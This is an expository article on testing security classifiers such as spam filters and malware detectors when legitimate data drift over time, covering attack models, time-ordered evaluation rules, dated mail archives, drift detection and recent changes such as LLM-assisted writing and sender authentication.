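# Testing the security of a classifier when legitimate data change over time

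## What a security test measures and where drift enters

A security classifier, such as a spam filter, malware detector or network intrusion detector, sorts incoming items into legitimate and malicious. Most learn to do this from labelled past examples. A security test measures how much worse the classifier performs when an attacker alters malicious items to evade it. Testers usually run the attack on a fixed collection of data, so that only the attacker's behaviour varies. In operation, legitimate data also change. People join newsletters, change jobs and write about new things, so a spam filter trained on last year's mail has to sort this year's. A test that accounts for this needs dated data, a description of how the data change when nobody is attacking, and an attack that starts from the changed data.

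### How a spam filter works and how it errs

A spam filter first turns each email into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes the message. In the simple "bag of words" scheme, each number stands for one word of a fixed vocabulary and is 1 if the email contains the word and 0 if it does not. From the vector the filter computes a score. A linear filter, the easiest kind to follow, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

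g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + w₀

Training sets the weights and the constant w₀. Words that occur mostly in spam tend to get positive weights, and words that occur mostly in legitimate mail (ham) tend to get negative ones. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), the filter classes a message as malicious when g(x) is zero or more and as legitimate otherwise. The threshold is therefore zero, and an operator can move it without retraining the filter.

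The false positive rate of such a filter is the share of legitimate samples that it classes as malicious, and its miss rate is the share of malicious samples that it classes as legitimate. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the miss rate. Most users would rather see some spam than lose a real message, and *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) assumes for one calculation that a false positive is about ten times as bad as a miss.

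Because the threshold is adjustable, a single pair of error rates can mislead. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) describes a comparison of 53 filters on 318,482 messages. On the public part of that mail, the open-source filter Bogofilter lost only 0.01% of the legitimate mail but missed 10.47% of the spam, while a filter from the CRM114 group lost 2.56% of the legitimate mail and missed 0.15% of the spam. At the same false positive rate of 0.1%, Bogofilter missed 3.4% of the spam and the CRM114 filter missed 2.6%, so most of the apparent difference between them came from where their thresholds were set.

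The usual remedy is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the pairs of error rates a filter can reach as its threshold varies. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen spam message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ham message. For the two filters above, it was about 0.9995 and 0.9996. AUC measures how well the scores rank the mail but not whether the threshold in use is still appropriate, which matters a good deal once the data change.

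### Drift, evasion and poisoning

Natural drift is any change in the data over time that nobody caused in order to mislead the classifier. Concept drift is a broader term in machine learning for any change in the joint distribution of features and labels. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, split that distribution into P(x), how common each kind of message is, and P(y|x), how likely a message of a given kind is to be spam. Either or both can change. If a user subscribes to ten cooking newsletters, P(x) changes because recipes become common in the inbox. The "Nigerian money" scam changed P(y|x). Fawcett points out that words such as "nigeria" and "assistance" were not strong signs of spam before it.

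Security papers often count attackers' adaptations as concept drift too. Fernando and Komninos treat the evolution of phishing as drift, and *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent and "partly adversarial", with new legitimate behaviours appearing throughout the life of a network. A security test has to distinguish attackers' adaptations from changes in legitimate data, because a designer would respond to them differently. Fawcett already distinguished them, listing the arms race between spammers and filters as a "separate reason" for drift, alongside the coming and going of products and scams.

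Attacks on the classifier itself fall into two main groups according to when they happen. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, places poisoning at the training stage, where the attacker controls some of the training data, and evasion at the deployment stage, where the attacker modifies samples given to the trained classifier. For example, a spammer may try to evade a filter by writing "che4p" for "cheap" or by padding an advertisement with words that are common in business letters. Poisoning requires a way to influence the training data. If an intrusion detector periodically relearns what normal traffic looks like, an attacker can send it specially prepared traffic while it is collecting samples.

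### Why cross-validation cannot stand in for either test

Cross-validation is the standard way to estimate how a classifier will perform. The tester shuffles the collected data, splits them into, say, ten parts, trains the classifier on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. The average error is a fair forecast if future data follow the same distribution as the collected data, an assumption statisticians call stationarity.

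Shuffling the data before splitting them hides the effect of natural drift. Each training set contains messages from the same weeks as the test set, so the classifier learns from information about that period that it could not have had in real use. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) calls this error temporal snooping. It is especially serious when malicious samples come in families, because one variant in the training set may be enough to identify many in the test set. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) examined well-known Android malware detectors on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They found that performance could fall by up to 50% once they removed this bias and a related one, an unrealistic proportion of malware in the data. Training on earlier data and testing on later data avoids temporal snooping, but it requires usable dates, since a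 single snapshot cannot exhibit drift however one splits it, as *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes.

Even when the data are split by date, the test set contains only old attacks, which spammers aimed at the filters of the time. The attacks that matter are those that will be devised against the new filter. No archive can contain them, because the filter did not exist when the mail was collected, so security testers simulate them. This is a form of what-if analysis, which Rizzi (2009), in the encyclopedia entry *What-If Analysis*, describes as measuring how changes in a set of independent variables affect a set of dependent variables in a simulation. In an evasion test, the independent variable is normally the attack budget, the most an attacker may change, such as the number of words altered in each spam email. The dependent variable might be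 the miss rate at a fixed threshold or the attack success rate, which is the share of malicious samples caught when unaltered that get through once manipulated.

Plotting performance against the attacker's budget can change which classifier a designer chooses. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) sketches two hypothetical classifiers. The first is more accurate when there is no attack, but it loses accuracy faster as the attack grows stronger. A designer relying on cross-validation would choose the first, but one who expects attacks may well prefer the second.

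### A model of data under attack

To simulate an attack in an orderly way, one has to say which parts of the data it changes and which parts it leaves alone. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, supplied a general model for this. (In Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2011), in *Design of robust classifiers for adversarial environments*, the same researchers had used an earlier model of data distribution to build classifiers that resist attack.)

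A security test starts with a set of labelled samples. X is the feature vector and Y is the class, either L for legitimate or M for malicious. The samples come from an unknown distribution p_D(X, Y), which can be written as p_D(Y) p_D(X|Y), where p_D(Y) is the proportion of each class and p_D(X|Y) is the distribution of features within a class. This factorization suits security testing better than the P(x) and P(y|x) of the drift literature, because an attacker may change how much malicious material arrives or what it looks like, and each of these has its own term.

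The next step adds a third variable, the manipulation flag A, which is true (T) if somebody altered the sample to mislead the classifier and false (F) otherwise. The whole model is then

p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A|Y) p(X|Y, A)

The factorization p(Y) p(A|Y) p(X|Y, A) describes how to generate a sample. The tester draws a class from p(Y), then draws from p(A|Y) whether the sample is manipulated, and finally draws the features from p(X|Y, A). The tester can specify different distributions for the training and test data, so the same model can represent both poisoning and evasion.

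Within each class, the features follow a mixture of manipulated and unmanipulated samples:

p(X|Y) = p(X|Y, A=T) p(A=T|Y) + p(X|Y, A=F) p(A=F|Y)

The factor p(A=T|Y) is the share of the class that the attacker controls. For example, suppose that 60% of incoming mail is spam, and that the word "meeting" occurs in 20% of legitimate messages and 2% of ordinary spam. With no attack, about 13% of the messages containing the word are spam, so a filter can reasonably treat it as a sign of legitimate mail. If spammers then manipulate half of their messages, and 70% of the manipulated ones contain "meeting", the word occurs in 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 2% = 36% of all spam, and about 73% of the messages containing it are spam. A filter that still gives the word its old weight will let much of this spam through.

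What remains is to say where the unmanipulated samples come from, and here Biggio and colleagues bring stationarity back:

p(X|Y, A=F) = p_D(X|Y)

The assumption is that data the attacker has not touched look exactly like the data the designer collected. The same assumption applies to the class proportions p(Y) whenever the attack leaves them alone. The tester can then use the collected samples as they are for the unmanipulated part and need only construct the attack samples. The result is also easier to interpret, because if only the attack changes, any loss of performance is due to the attack.

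Other researchers have knowingly made a similar simplification about ham. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) presents a learning method that lets the malicious class change freely but assumes the legitimate class stays fixed. The paper tests the method by training on email from a 2005 collection and testing on a 2007 one, and it acknowledges that the assumption does not strictly hold for such data. It justifies the assumption on the grounds that spam evolves much faster than ham. This may be true, but even a slow change in ham can cause too many false positives when the tolerable rate is a fraction of a percent.

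*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a malware detector on the first three months of a 14-month collection, set its threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%, and tested it on each later month. AUC never fell below 0.9986, so the ranking of files stayed almost perfect, but the false positive rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Because the detector and threshold were fixed and the false positive rate depends only on legitimate files, the differences between months must come from those files or from how they were collected. A test built on the equation above would have kept that rate constant by assumption.

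### Letting the unmanipulated part change

Biggio and colleagues saw this limit and indicated a way past it. If a designer also cares about changes that no adversary causes, and they name the drifting content of legitimate emails as an example, the unmanipulated distribution can vary with time according to some model:

p(X, Y, A=F, t)

The designer then evaluates security at time t by defining the attack distribution, p(X, Y, A=T, t), as a function of this one. The letter t works as an index: there is one such distribution for January, another for February, and so on. The unmanipulated part is the baseline at time t. (Read strictly as a probability, p(X, Y, A=F, t) adds up to the share of samples that are unmanipulated at that time, and dividing by this share gives the distribution of the baseline samples themselves.)

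The attack has to be a function of the baseline because attackers work with current messages against the current filter. A spammer alters the advertisement he wants to send this month, and if he adds innocent words, he gains most from those that the current filter treats as strong signs of legitimate mail. In the invented example, suppose that the users' company changes its habits and the share of ham containing "meeting" falls from 20% to 5%. Without any attack, the proportion of spam among messages with the word rises from 13% to about 38%, so the word is weaker evidence of legitimacy. Padding spam with it will work for as long as the filter keeps the old weight, and much less well after retraining. Simulating December's attack with January's mail would therefore get both the starting messages and the useful words wrong.

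The extension applies to unmanipulated spam as well as ham, because A=F covers every unmanipulated sample. Fawcett gives an example from April 2003, when sellers of playing cards depicting "Iraq's Most Wanted" advertised them mainly through spam, in enormous quantities. The campaign soon faded. A filter that had never seen such messages might have missed some of them, though the sellers were following the news and had no need to disguise anything. The word "christmas" also surges in spam late in the year. Both are natural drift in the malicious class, whereas writing "v.ia.g.ra" is manipulation. The distinction depends on the sender's purpose, which a stored email does not record, and some cases are unclear. A spammer may drop a product because it no longer sells or because filters have learned to catch it. The malware study has the same ambiguity. Families absent from the training data grew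 from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and the detector caught them less reliably than known families, but the figures alone do not show how many of their makers were trying to evade detection.

The baseline also includes the proportion of spam to legitimate mail. Fawcett combined one archive's spam for 2002 with his own legitimate mail and found that spam made up between about 67% and 99% of the weekly total. In another person's mail over a single month, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90%. A change in proportion alone does not change the false positive rate or the miss rate, since each concerns only one class, but it does change what the user finds in the spam folder. For example, if a filter has a false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, and 32% of 1,000 messages are spam, the folder holds 288 spam messages and about 7 legitimate ones. If 90% are spam, it holds 810 spam messages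 and 1 legitimate one. A tester who reports overall accuracy, or the share of flagged mail that is spam, could mistake such a shift for a change in the filter's security.

Biggio and colleagues describe the extension in two sentences, citing earlier work on simulating changing data for model selection. They do not specify a model for email or the function that links the attack to the baseline. None of their three application examples (spam filtering, biometric authentication and network intrusion detection) uses the extension. In all three, the unmanipulated samples used in the test follow the collected distribution p_D, and the attacker does not alter legitimate samples. The spam and intrusion examples use training data from an earlier period than their test data, so there may be a little natural drift between the two, which Biggio and colleagues do not measure.

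### What drift studies and security tests are for

A footnote in the same paper may partly explain why the extension stayed so short. According to the footnote, the two kinds of evaluation have different goals. An evaluation under concept drift should show whether a classifier can recover quickly after the data have changed, while a security evaluation should identify the attacks that a designer ought to counter before deploying the classifier.

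The comparison Cormack describes is close to the first kind. Each filter received the messages one at a time and learned the correct class after every decision, so it could keep adjusting. But the footnote describes the aims of drift research rather narrowly. Kan and colleagues introduced a measure of how well a classifier maintains its performance over time, which applies even to a classifier that never retrains and so never recovers. They ask how long a detector stays useful, and a designer can ask that before deployment.

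The more lasting difference between drift and attacks is in the evidence available for each. Natural drift happens whether or not anyone is testing, so a researcher with dated mail can replay it and count the errors. An attack on a new filter has not happened yet, so the tester has to simulate one, and the result holds only for the attacker's budget, knowledge of the filter and kind of alteration that the tester chose. The same limit applies to a test that combines drift with an attack, even when the baseline comes from real mail. A designer deciding in January whether a filter will be safe to run until December has no December mail to replay, and so has to assume a baseline as well as an attack.

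## Collecting dated mail and measuring how the legitimate part changes

A designer who must assume what next December's mail will look like can start with how mail changed in earlier years. This requires an archive where every message has a trustworthy date and a correct label, and where differences between months reflect changes in the mail, not in the collection method. Few public collections meet these requirements. Fawcett warned in 2003 that the data sets then popular with machine learning researchers lacked reliable timestamps, and people rarely agree to publish their private mail. Much of the evidence on drift in legitimate email therefore comes from studies of one or two private mailboxes.

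### Dates and delivery order

The tester should store each message with the time the recipient's mail server accepted it, and keep the messages in that order. The sender's software also writes a date in the email, but that date can be false.

Program files have the same problem. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) compared the build date written inside 2.9 million Windows programs with the date when each program was first submitted to a scanning service. The two dates often disagreed, in benign programs as well as in malware. Some causes are innocent, such as a company restoring the same virtual machine before every build, which gives each new program the same old date. A tester who discarded oddly dated messages as the work of spammers could lose legitimate mail in the same way. Raff and Kapoor also tried to predict the submission date from a file's contents, but the errors covered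 a substantial part of the collection period, so a date that nobody recorded at the time is hard to reconstruct.

Messages should be dated by when they arrive, even if their content is old. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) twice rebuilt a collection of Android apps with build dates from 2014 to 2018, once from the apps a large archive held in 2019 and once from those it held in 2025. The two versions contained different malware, because old malware keeps reappearing and enters the archive late. Chow and colleagues recommend dating an app by its publication in the app market, since a detector on that market would have had to classify it then. The equivalent for email is delivery time, so a two-year-old advertisement that a spammer resends today counts as today's mail.

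### Training only on the past

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) set out rules for time-ordered tests in the original version of *TESSERACT*, the Android malware study that Kan and colleagues later extended. There are three:

1. Every training sample is older than every test sample.
2. Within each test window, the legitimate and malicious samples come from the same period. The same should hold for the training data.
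3. The share of malicious samples in the test data is close to the share that the classifier will meet in use.

The rules make a large difference. Drebin, a linear malware detector, had an F1 score of 0.91 under cross-validation and 0.58 under all three rules. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged apps that are malware, and recall, the share of malware that the detector flags.)

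Breaking the second rule alone gave Drebin a score of 0.77. If the malware in a collection is older than the legitimate apps, a detector can learn to treat any app that uses a recent Android function as legitimate, because the malware predates the function. Mismatched periods can also lower the score. On the larger data set of Kan and colleagues, they reduced Drebin's score from 0.47 to 0.30, probably because a clue to a sample's age hurts the classifier unless it points to the same class in the test data as in the training data, in which case it helps.

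The third rule is harder to apply to email than to apps. Pendlebury and colleagues held malware at about 10% of their data, within 8% to 12% each month. The share of spam in a mailbox swings much more widely, and Fawcett worked out what such swings mean for choosing a filter, using the quantity

PCF = p(spam) × c_miss / (p(spam) × c_miss + p(ham) × c_fp)

where c_miss and c_fp are the costs of a miss and a false positive. PCF (the probability cost function) runs from 0, where only false positives matter, to 1, where only misses matter. If a false positive costs ten times as much as a miss, PCF is 0.04 on a day when 32% of the mail is spam and 0.47 on a day when 90% is. One month of ordinary mail therefore covered nearly half of the possible range, and the best filter at one end need not be the best at the other. The safest course is to leave each window's actual proportion as it was and to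 report the false positive rate and the miss rate separately.

To summarize performance over N test windows, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the chosen performance measure in window k, then

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Over 24 months, a neural network had an AUT of 0.64 and Drebin had 0.58, although Drebin did better in the first few months and cross-validation had suggested that the two were about equal. Because AUT is an average, it can obscure one very bad month, so testers should also publish the monthly figures.

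The choice of dates can also affect the result. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on one year and tested them on the next. In one collection, Drebin's AUT ranged from 0.63 to 0.80 depending on the year. They recommend repeating the test as the split moves through the data, and reporting the mean and standard deviation.

### Windows, late labels and duplicates

A short time window contains few legitimate messages, and a long one blends together changes the tester wants to see. The tolerable false positive rate sets a rough minimum for the number of legitimate messages in a window. Suppose a window holds 5,000 legitimate messages and the filter misclassifies five. The measured rate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%. If the filter makes no errors on n messages, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in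 *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, settled on a one-month window by trial. For the mailbox with more legitimate mail, they moved the window 15 days at a time to see more intermediate points.

The best training window may be longer than the best test window. In *Learning-Based Spam Filters*, Bryl (2006) trained a naive Bayes filter, which treats each feature as independent evidence, on 240 messages from either a single month or two months. In 15 comparisons, the two-month sample produced fewer false positives than both of its single months five times and more than both only once. Bryl attributes this to the greater variety of mail in a longer period, which means the filter learns less that is specific to one date.

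Labels often arrive later than messages. A user may move a legitimate message out of the spam folder after a week, or never notice it. The delay is longer for malware. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their collection in December 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. Each message therefore needs two dates, one for its arrival and one for its label. When the tester simulates training a filter on March 1, the training data should include only labels that existed on that date. The tester then scores the results with the final, corrected labels.

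Removing duplicates takes some judgement. *LFreeDA* (2025), a study of Windows malware, used a cryptographic hash to check that no file occurred twice within or across months. A hash detects only identical copies, though, and spammers often change a few characters between messages. Researchers should remove copies that the collection process created, such as the same message in an inbox and a backup, but keep repeats that the recipient really received. A weekly newsletter built on the same template is part of that person's mail, and a filter in use would already have processed last week's issue. Deleting such repeats would make legitimate mail look more changeable than it was.

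The *LFreeDA* experiment also left out June 2024, the month between its March to May training data and its later test data. A gap like this keeps one campaign from appearing in both sets. It also withholds a month of data that a real filter would have had, so the experiment tests a filter that is already a month out of date.

### One mailbox or many

If one of a hundred users joins ten newsletters, the group's pooled mail hardly changes, but that user may lose many messages to the filter. A tester with many mailboxes should therefore record which one each message came from, and measure change and errors in each before averaging. The set of mailboxes should also stay the same throughout. Fawcett declined to draw conclusions about spam volume from one long-running archive because its owner had deleted several old accounts, which reduced the volume.

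Another weakness of mail from a single organization is that one event can affect everyone in it. Martins da Cruz and Cormack tried the public collection of mail from Enron, an American energy company, and found it unsuitable for studying the age of messages. Legitimate mail rose from 2,630 messages in September 2001 to 10,413 in October, as the company was failing.

Legitimate and malicious samples should come from the same source as well as the same period. Researchers can easily gather spam with spam traps, which are addresses they advertise to attract it, but traps receive no real correspondence, so the ham has to come from somewhere else. Chow and colleagues measured the effect of mixing sources in Android data. Drebin's F1 score was 0.90 when the legitimate apps came from one group of markets and the malware from another, but it fell to 0.08 when they swapped the two sources in the test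 data. The detector had mostly learned to recognize the market. In the same way, a spam filter trained on spam from a trap and ham from an office could learn to recognize the trap's address.

### Temporal cues and the ageing experiment

Even in a single mailbox, a filter can learn to tell old mail from new instead of ham from spam if its training ham and training spam differ in age. Martins da Cruz and Cormack came across this problem while studying whether old mail is still useful for training. Fresh examples of one class may be much easier to get than fresh examples of the other, so an operator may want to renew only the spam, for example, and keep the old ham.

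The data came from two private mailboxes on different continents. One, called MrX, received about 160,000 messages in eight months, of which 8,017 were legitimate. The other, MrJ, received about 207,000 in eleven months, about 72,000 of them legitimate, and its owner subscribed to many newsletters and discussion lists. The filter was a logistic regression, a linear filter that turns its score into a probability. Its features were sequences of four characters from the first 3,500 characters of each message.

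The test set was always the most recent month. In the baseline run, the filter trained on the month just before it. Martins da Cruz and Cormack then moved the training month further into the past, either for both classes, for ham only, or for spam only. Because the test messages stayed the same, any difference between runs came from the training data. The main measure was 1 − AUC, so lower values are better.

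In MrX, with the original headers in place, 1 − AUC was 0.02% for the most recent training mail. It rose to 0.2% when both classes were about six months old, and was 0.1% at seven months. Replacing only the old spam or only the old ham with new mail made the results substantially worse, even though newer training data should have helped. With old ham and new spam, the filter misclassified a much larger share of ham, even when the ham was only a month or two old, and made almost no errors on spam. With old spam and new ham, the opposite happened. The filter was learning to tell new messages from old ones, so when all the new training messages were spam, it classed the new messages in the test set as spam too.

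The headers seemed the likely cause of the effect of mismatched ages because they are full of dates. Removing the entire headers eliminated the effect, but it also removed much of the evidence about spam. Without headers, 1 − AUC was 0.6% with recent training mail and reached 1.7% with old mail. Removing only the explicit dates made no measurable difference.

Martins da Cruz and Cormack then trained the spam filter itself to separate the newest training month from the oldest, and looked at which features it relied on. These temporal cues included daylight saving offsets, the names and software versions of mail servers, message identifiers generated from the clock, dates in quoted replies, and seasonal remarks such as thanks for a great 2006. After simple scripts removed these cues, performance with recent training mail was as good as before and the effect of mismatched ages disappeared. Old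 spam with new ham worked nearly as well as all-new training data, and much better than all-old data.

The result for MrJ was less clear. With the cues removed, 1 − AUC rose from about 0.015% to 0.025% as both classes aged, but the 95% confidence interval stayed at roughly 0.005% to 0.05% throughout. These figures do not establish that ageing did any harm, although comparing the runs message by message on the shared test set might have been more sensitive. Mismatched ages still seem to have had some effect, because old spam with new ham did worse than old spam with old ham over much of the period. Martins da Cruz and Cormack suspect that topical references remained, such as spam about the 2008 US presidential election. The clearer result for MrX is not necessarily more reliable, because they give no confidence interval for it and MrX had only about 1,000 legitimate messages a month.

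In two further experiments, they varied which part of each message they gave the filter and how they updated the filter. In MrJ, the filter did best with whole messages and nearly as well with headers alone. With bodies alone, 1 − AUC rose from 0.02% to 0.1% as the training mail aged, which suggests that what people and spammers write changes faster than the routes their messages take. Adding new messages of both classes to the training data worked best. Adding only one class reduced the errors on that class but increased them on the other.

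A security tester can use the same search for cues, but deleting every feature that separates old ham from new ham would also delete the drift that the test is meant to measure. A server's version number can be deleted because it is useful only for dating a message. The name of a newsletter that the user subscribed to in March also shows that a message is not from February, but it should be kept because the newsletter's arrival is part of the drift.

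### Whether legitimate mail changes less than spam

A tester should not assume that ham hardly changes over time. Many people who work on spam do assume this, because people do not often change the way they write, and Martins da Cruz and Cormack began with the same assumption. In MrX, however, training on old ham and new spam did more harm than training on old spam and new ham, even after they had removed the temporal cues. If the ham had stayed the same, old ham should have been about as good as new. In MrJ there was little difference between the two. When the filter kept learning from new messages in MrJ, new spam alone helped more than new ham alone, which fits the usual assumption better. These results come from two mailboxes and one kind of filter, so they do not settle which class changes more in general.

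In the MrJ run with the oldest training spam, the filter misclassified 60 legitimate messages, and 26 of them were newsletters from the *New York Times*, CBS, CNN and Fox News to which the recipient had newly subscribed. The test month contained 5,395 legitimate messages, so the false positive rate was about 1.1% with the newsletters and would have been about 0.6% without them. Martins da Cruz and Cormack discounted these errors as an abnormality, which was reasonable for their question about training data. A test of how a filter copes with natural drift would count them, because the recipient's legitimate mail changed without any attack. The new subscriptions can't fully explain the errors, though. The test messages were the same in every run and the errors jumped only when the training spam was old, so the old spam must also have contributed.

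Bryl had already argued in 2006 that legitimate mail often changes more abruptly than spam. A user may join a busy mailing list, start writing to a friend abroad, or receive hundreds of comment notifications after a controversial blog post. He tested this on his own mailbox, 3,170 messages received between September 2005 and March 2006. He trained the filter on 240 messages from one month and tested it on each later month, using only the headers. The filter never missed more than 3% of the spam, but its false positive rate varied enormously:

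| Trained on | Oct | Nov | Dec | Jan | Feb | Mar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| October | | 2.2% | 5.2% | 16.8% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| November | | | 1.7% | 5.0% | 2.2% | 0% |
| December | | | | 17.8% | 15.2% | 13.2% |
| January | | | | | 3.6% | 0% |
| February | | | | | | 4.2% |

The errors did not grow steadily with the age of the training data. Training on December mail gave poor results, and January mail was hard to classify, possibly because many of its messages came from new correspondents. A filter trained on September mail did better on March mail than one trained on February mail. However, the samples are small. January had only about 100 legitimate messages, so an error rate of 17.8% means about 18 errors. The zeros for March come from about 190 messages and are compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.6%.

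The usual assumption of stability may hold for how individuals write but not for ham as a whole. A person's mail also depends on who writes to them, and much of it comes from machines. TechRadar's *'Email is at an inflection point'* (2026) reports an estimate by the web hosting company Hostinger that people write only 13% of emails. The rest includes messages from business software and other automated senders. The estimate reflects the mail that one company handles, but it suggests that any stability in how people write applies to only a small part of email traffic.

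### Testing each class for change

The error rates in Bryl's table apply to one filter. A two-sample test is more general: it checks whether two sets of messages could plausibly have come from the same distribution. *Online detection and infographic explanation of spam reviews with data drift adaptation* (2024) divides drift detection into four stages: retrieving the data, modelling them, calculating a test statistic, and testing a hypothesis. For dated mail, this means choosing two time windows, turning their messages into features, computing a number that grows with the difference between the windows, and working out how often a number that large would occur if nothing had changed.

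The tester should measure changes separately for ham and spam. As *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes, a tester can detect a change in the mail as a whole without labels, but such a change can mislead. Suppose that "meeting" occurs in 20% of ham and 2% of spam. If the share of spam rises from 60% to 90%, the proportion of all mail containing the word falls from 9.2% to 3.8%, although neither class has changed.

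For a single word, a chi-squared test is enough. If two windows contain n legitimate messages each, and the word occurs in a share a of one window and b of the other, the statistic is

χ² = n (a − b)² / [2m(1 − m)], where m = (a + b)/2

A χ² value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If the word falls from 20% to 16% of ham and each window holds 500 messages, χ² is 2.7 and the change could be due to chance. With 5,000 messages in each window, the same fall gives a χ² of 27. Because χ² depends on the amount of mail as well as the size of the change, a tester should report both.

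Fawcett used a test of this kind on a year of spam. He marked a word as bursting in a given week if it occurred more than four times and its frequency differed from its weekly average at the 1% significance level. This picked out the vocabulary of the "Nigerian money" scam in week 18. Testing a whole vocabulary requires a stricter threshold, because at the 1% level about one unchanged word in a hundred will appear to have changed. A vocabulary of 10,000 words would therefore produce about 100 false alarms in each comparison.

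Testing words one at a time can also miss changes in how they combine. An alternative is to train a classifier to tell the two windows apart:

1. Take equal numbers of legitimate messages from an earlier and a later window, and remove the temporal cues.
2. Train a classifier on half of them to predict which window a message came from.
3. Measure its AUC on the other half. A value near 0.5 means that it cannot tell the windows apart, and a value near 1 means that they hardly overlap.
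4. Shuffle the window labels and repeat the procedure several hundred times. The share of shuffled runs with an AUC at least as high as the real one estimates how often chance alone would produce it.
5. Do the same for spam.

Martins da Cruz and Cormack found their cues in essentially this way, so the features with the largest weights can serve both purposes. They are candidates for removal in an early pass and describe the drift in a later one. Messages in one conversation resemble each other and are not independent evidence, so the shuffling should keep each conversation together. Given enough mail, almost any two months will differ detectably, so the AUC for months eleven apart is most informative when compared with the AUC for neighbouring months.

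The tester should also run a fixed filter with a fixed threshold over every window and count its errors in each class, because a detectable change may be harmless to a particular filter, and a small change may be harmful if it affects messages close to the threshold. The threshold matters because, in the malware data of *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the false positive rate rose to several times its target while AUC barely changed.

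### Language models and sender authentication

The mailbox studies are from 2006 and 2009, and legitimate mail has since changed in at least two ways that affect many users at once. One is that people now write with the help of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best measurements of this are for text other than email. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that by late 2024, LLMs had helped to write about 18% of the text of consumer complaints about financial services, up to 24% of corporate press releases, nearly 14% of United Nations press releases and just under 10% of job postings by small firms. Growth appeared to have levelled off by then. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates from changes in word frequencies that 89% of biomedical papers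 were written with LLM help at the end of 2025. The two papers' estimates can't be compared directly, because the first measures the share of text and the second the share of papers with any LLM help, but given both, it seems unlikely that use stopped growing everywhere in 2024.

The evidence on AI use in email itself comes mostly from surveys. In *AI is creating a trust gap in American business email*, a mid-2026 survey of 1,000 US adults by Exclaimer, which sells email software, 65% of respondents said they used AI in some part of their communications. That figure counts anyone who uses AI at all, so the share of messages written with AI could be much lower or, among heavy users, higher.

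A dated archive would allow a better estimate. Researchers at Columbia University and the security company Barracuda Networks studied AI-written malicious email and calibrated their detectors on messages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when LLMs wrote almost no email. The same method would work on ham from a mailbox that goes back far enough. Polished, uniform phrasing will probably become more common in legitimate mail, so any weight a spam filter had given it would be out of date.

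The other change began in February 2024. Since then, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them, so that the receiving server can verify that each message comes from the domain it names. These senders must also make it easy to unsubscribe. Yahoo introduced similar rules. In November 2025 Google began to enforce its rules more strictly, with temporary and permanent rejections.

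According to Google figures cited in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a reduction of 265 billion. Validity, another email company, cites a Yahoo figure of a 70% increase in the use of authentication. The 75% fall that Google announced in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023) relates to an earlier requirement and should not be added to these figures. None of the figures separates ham from spam, so they cannot be used to determine how much of the fall came from legitimate senders who complied and how much from spammers whom Gmail turned away.

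Such a rule can change what a header feature indicates within months. A missing authentication record was unremarkable in a legitimate newsletter before the rule but is more suspicious after it. The record's presence also suggests that a message is recent, but a tester cannot simply delete the record, because it is real evidence about spam. The practical remedy is to keep spam and legitimate mail in the same time window and to note the date of the rule in the archive. Stricter enforcement also affects which messages reach the archive. The server rejects some messages before they reach the mailbox, so ham collected after November 2025 may lack some legitimate senders who failed to comply, which would make the change in legitimate mail look larger than it was.

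## Modelling how legitimate mail changes

An archive records how mail changed in the past, but a security test also needs a model that can generate unmanipulated messages for any month, including future ones. Biggio and colleagues left this model, p(X, Y, A=F, t), open. A tester can replay observed months, mix fixed kinds of mail in changing proportions, move the parameters of a distribution along a trend, or forecast future messages. Replay stays closest to real mail. The other three methods can produce messages unlike those in the archive, but each requires extra assumptions.

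### Replaying observed months

Replay means running the archive's months through the test in their original order. The procedure of Biggio and colleagues picks each unmanipulated message at random, with replacement, from a pool of collected messages of the same class. To allow replay, the tester only has to keep a separate pool for each month, so that March's unmanipulated legitimate messages are drawn from the legitimate mail that arrived in March.

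The main advantage of drawing test messages from an archive is that the tester doesn't need a mathematical model of the mail. Words that occur together in real messages also occur together in the test. But the archive records only one way the mail changed, and drawing from it repeatedly adds no information. A tester can resample a month's 500 legitimate messages to fill a test set of 10,000, but the measured false positive rate will be no more precise than with the original 500. The archived spam also includes old attacks, which become part of the baseline if the tester treats all of it as unmanipulated.

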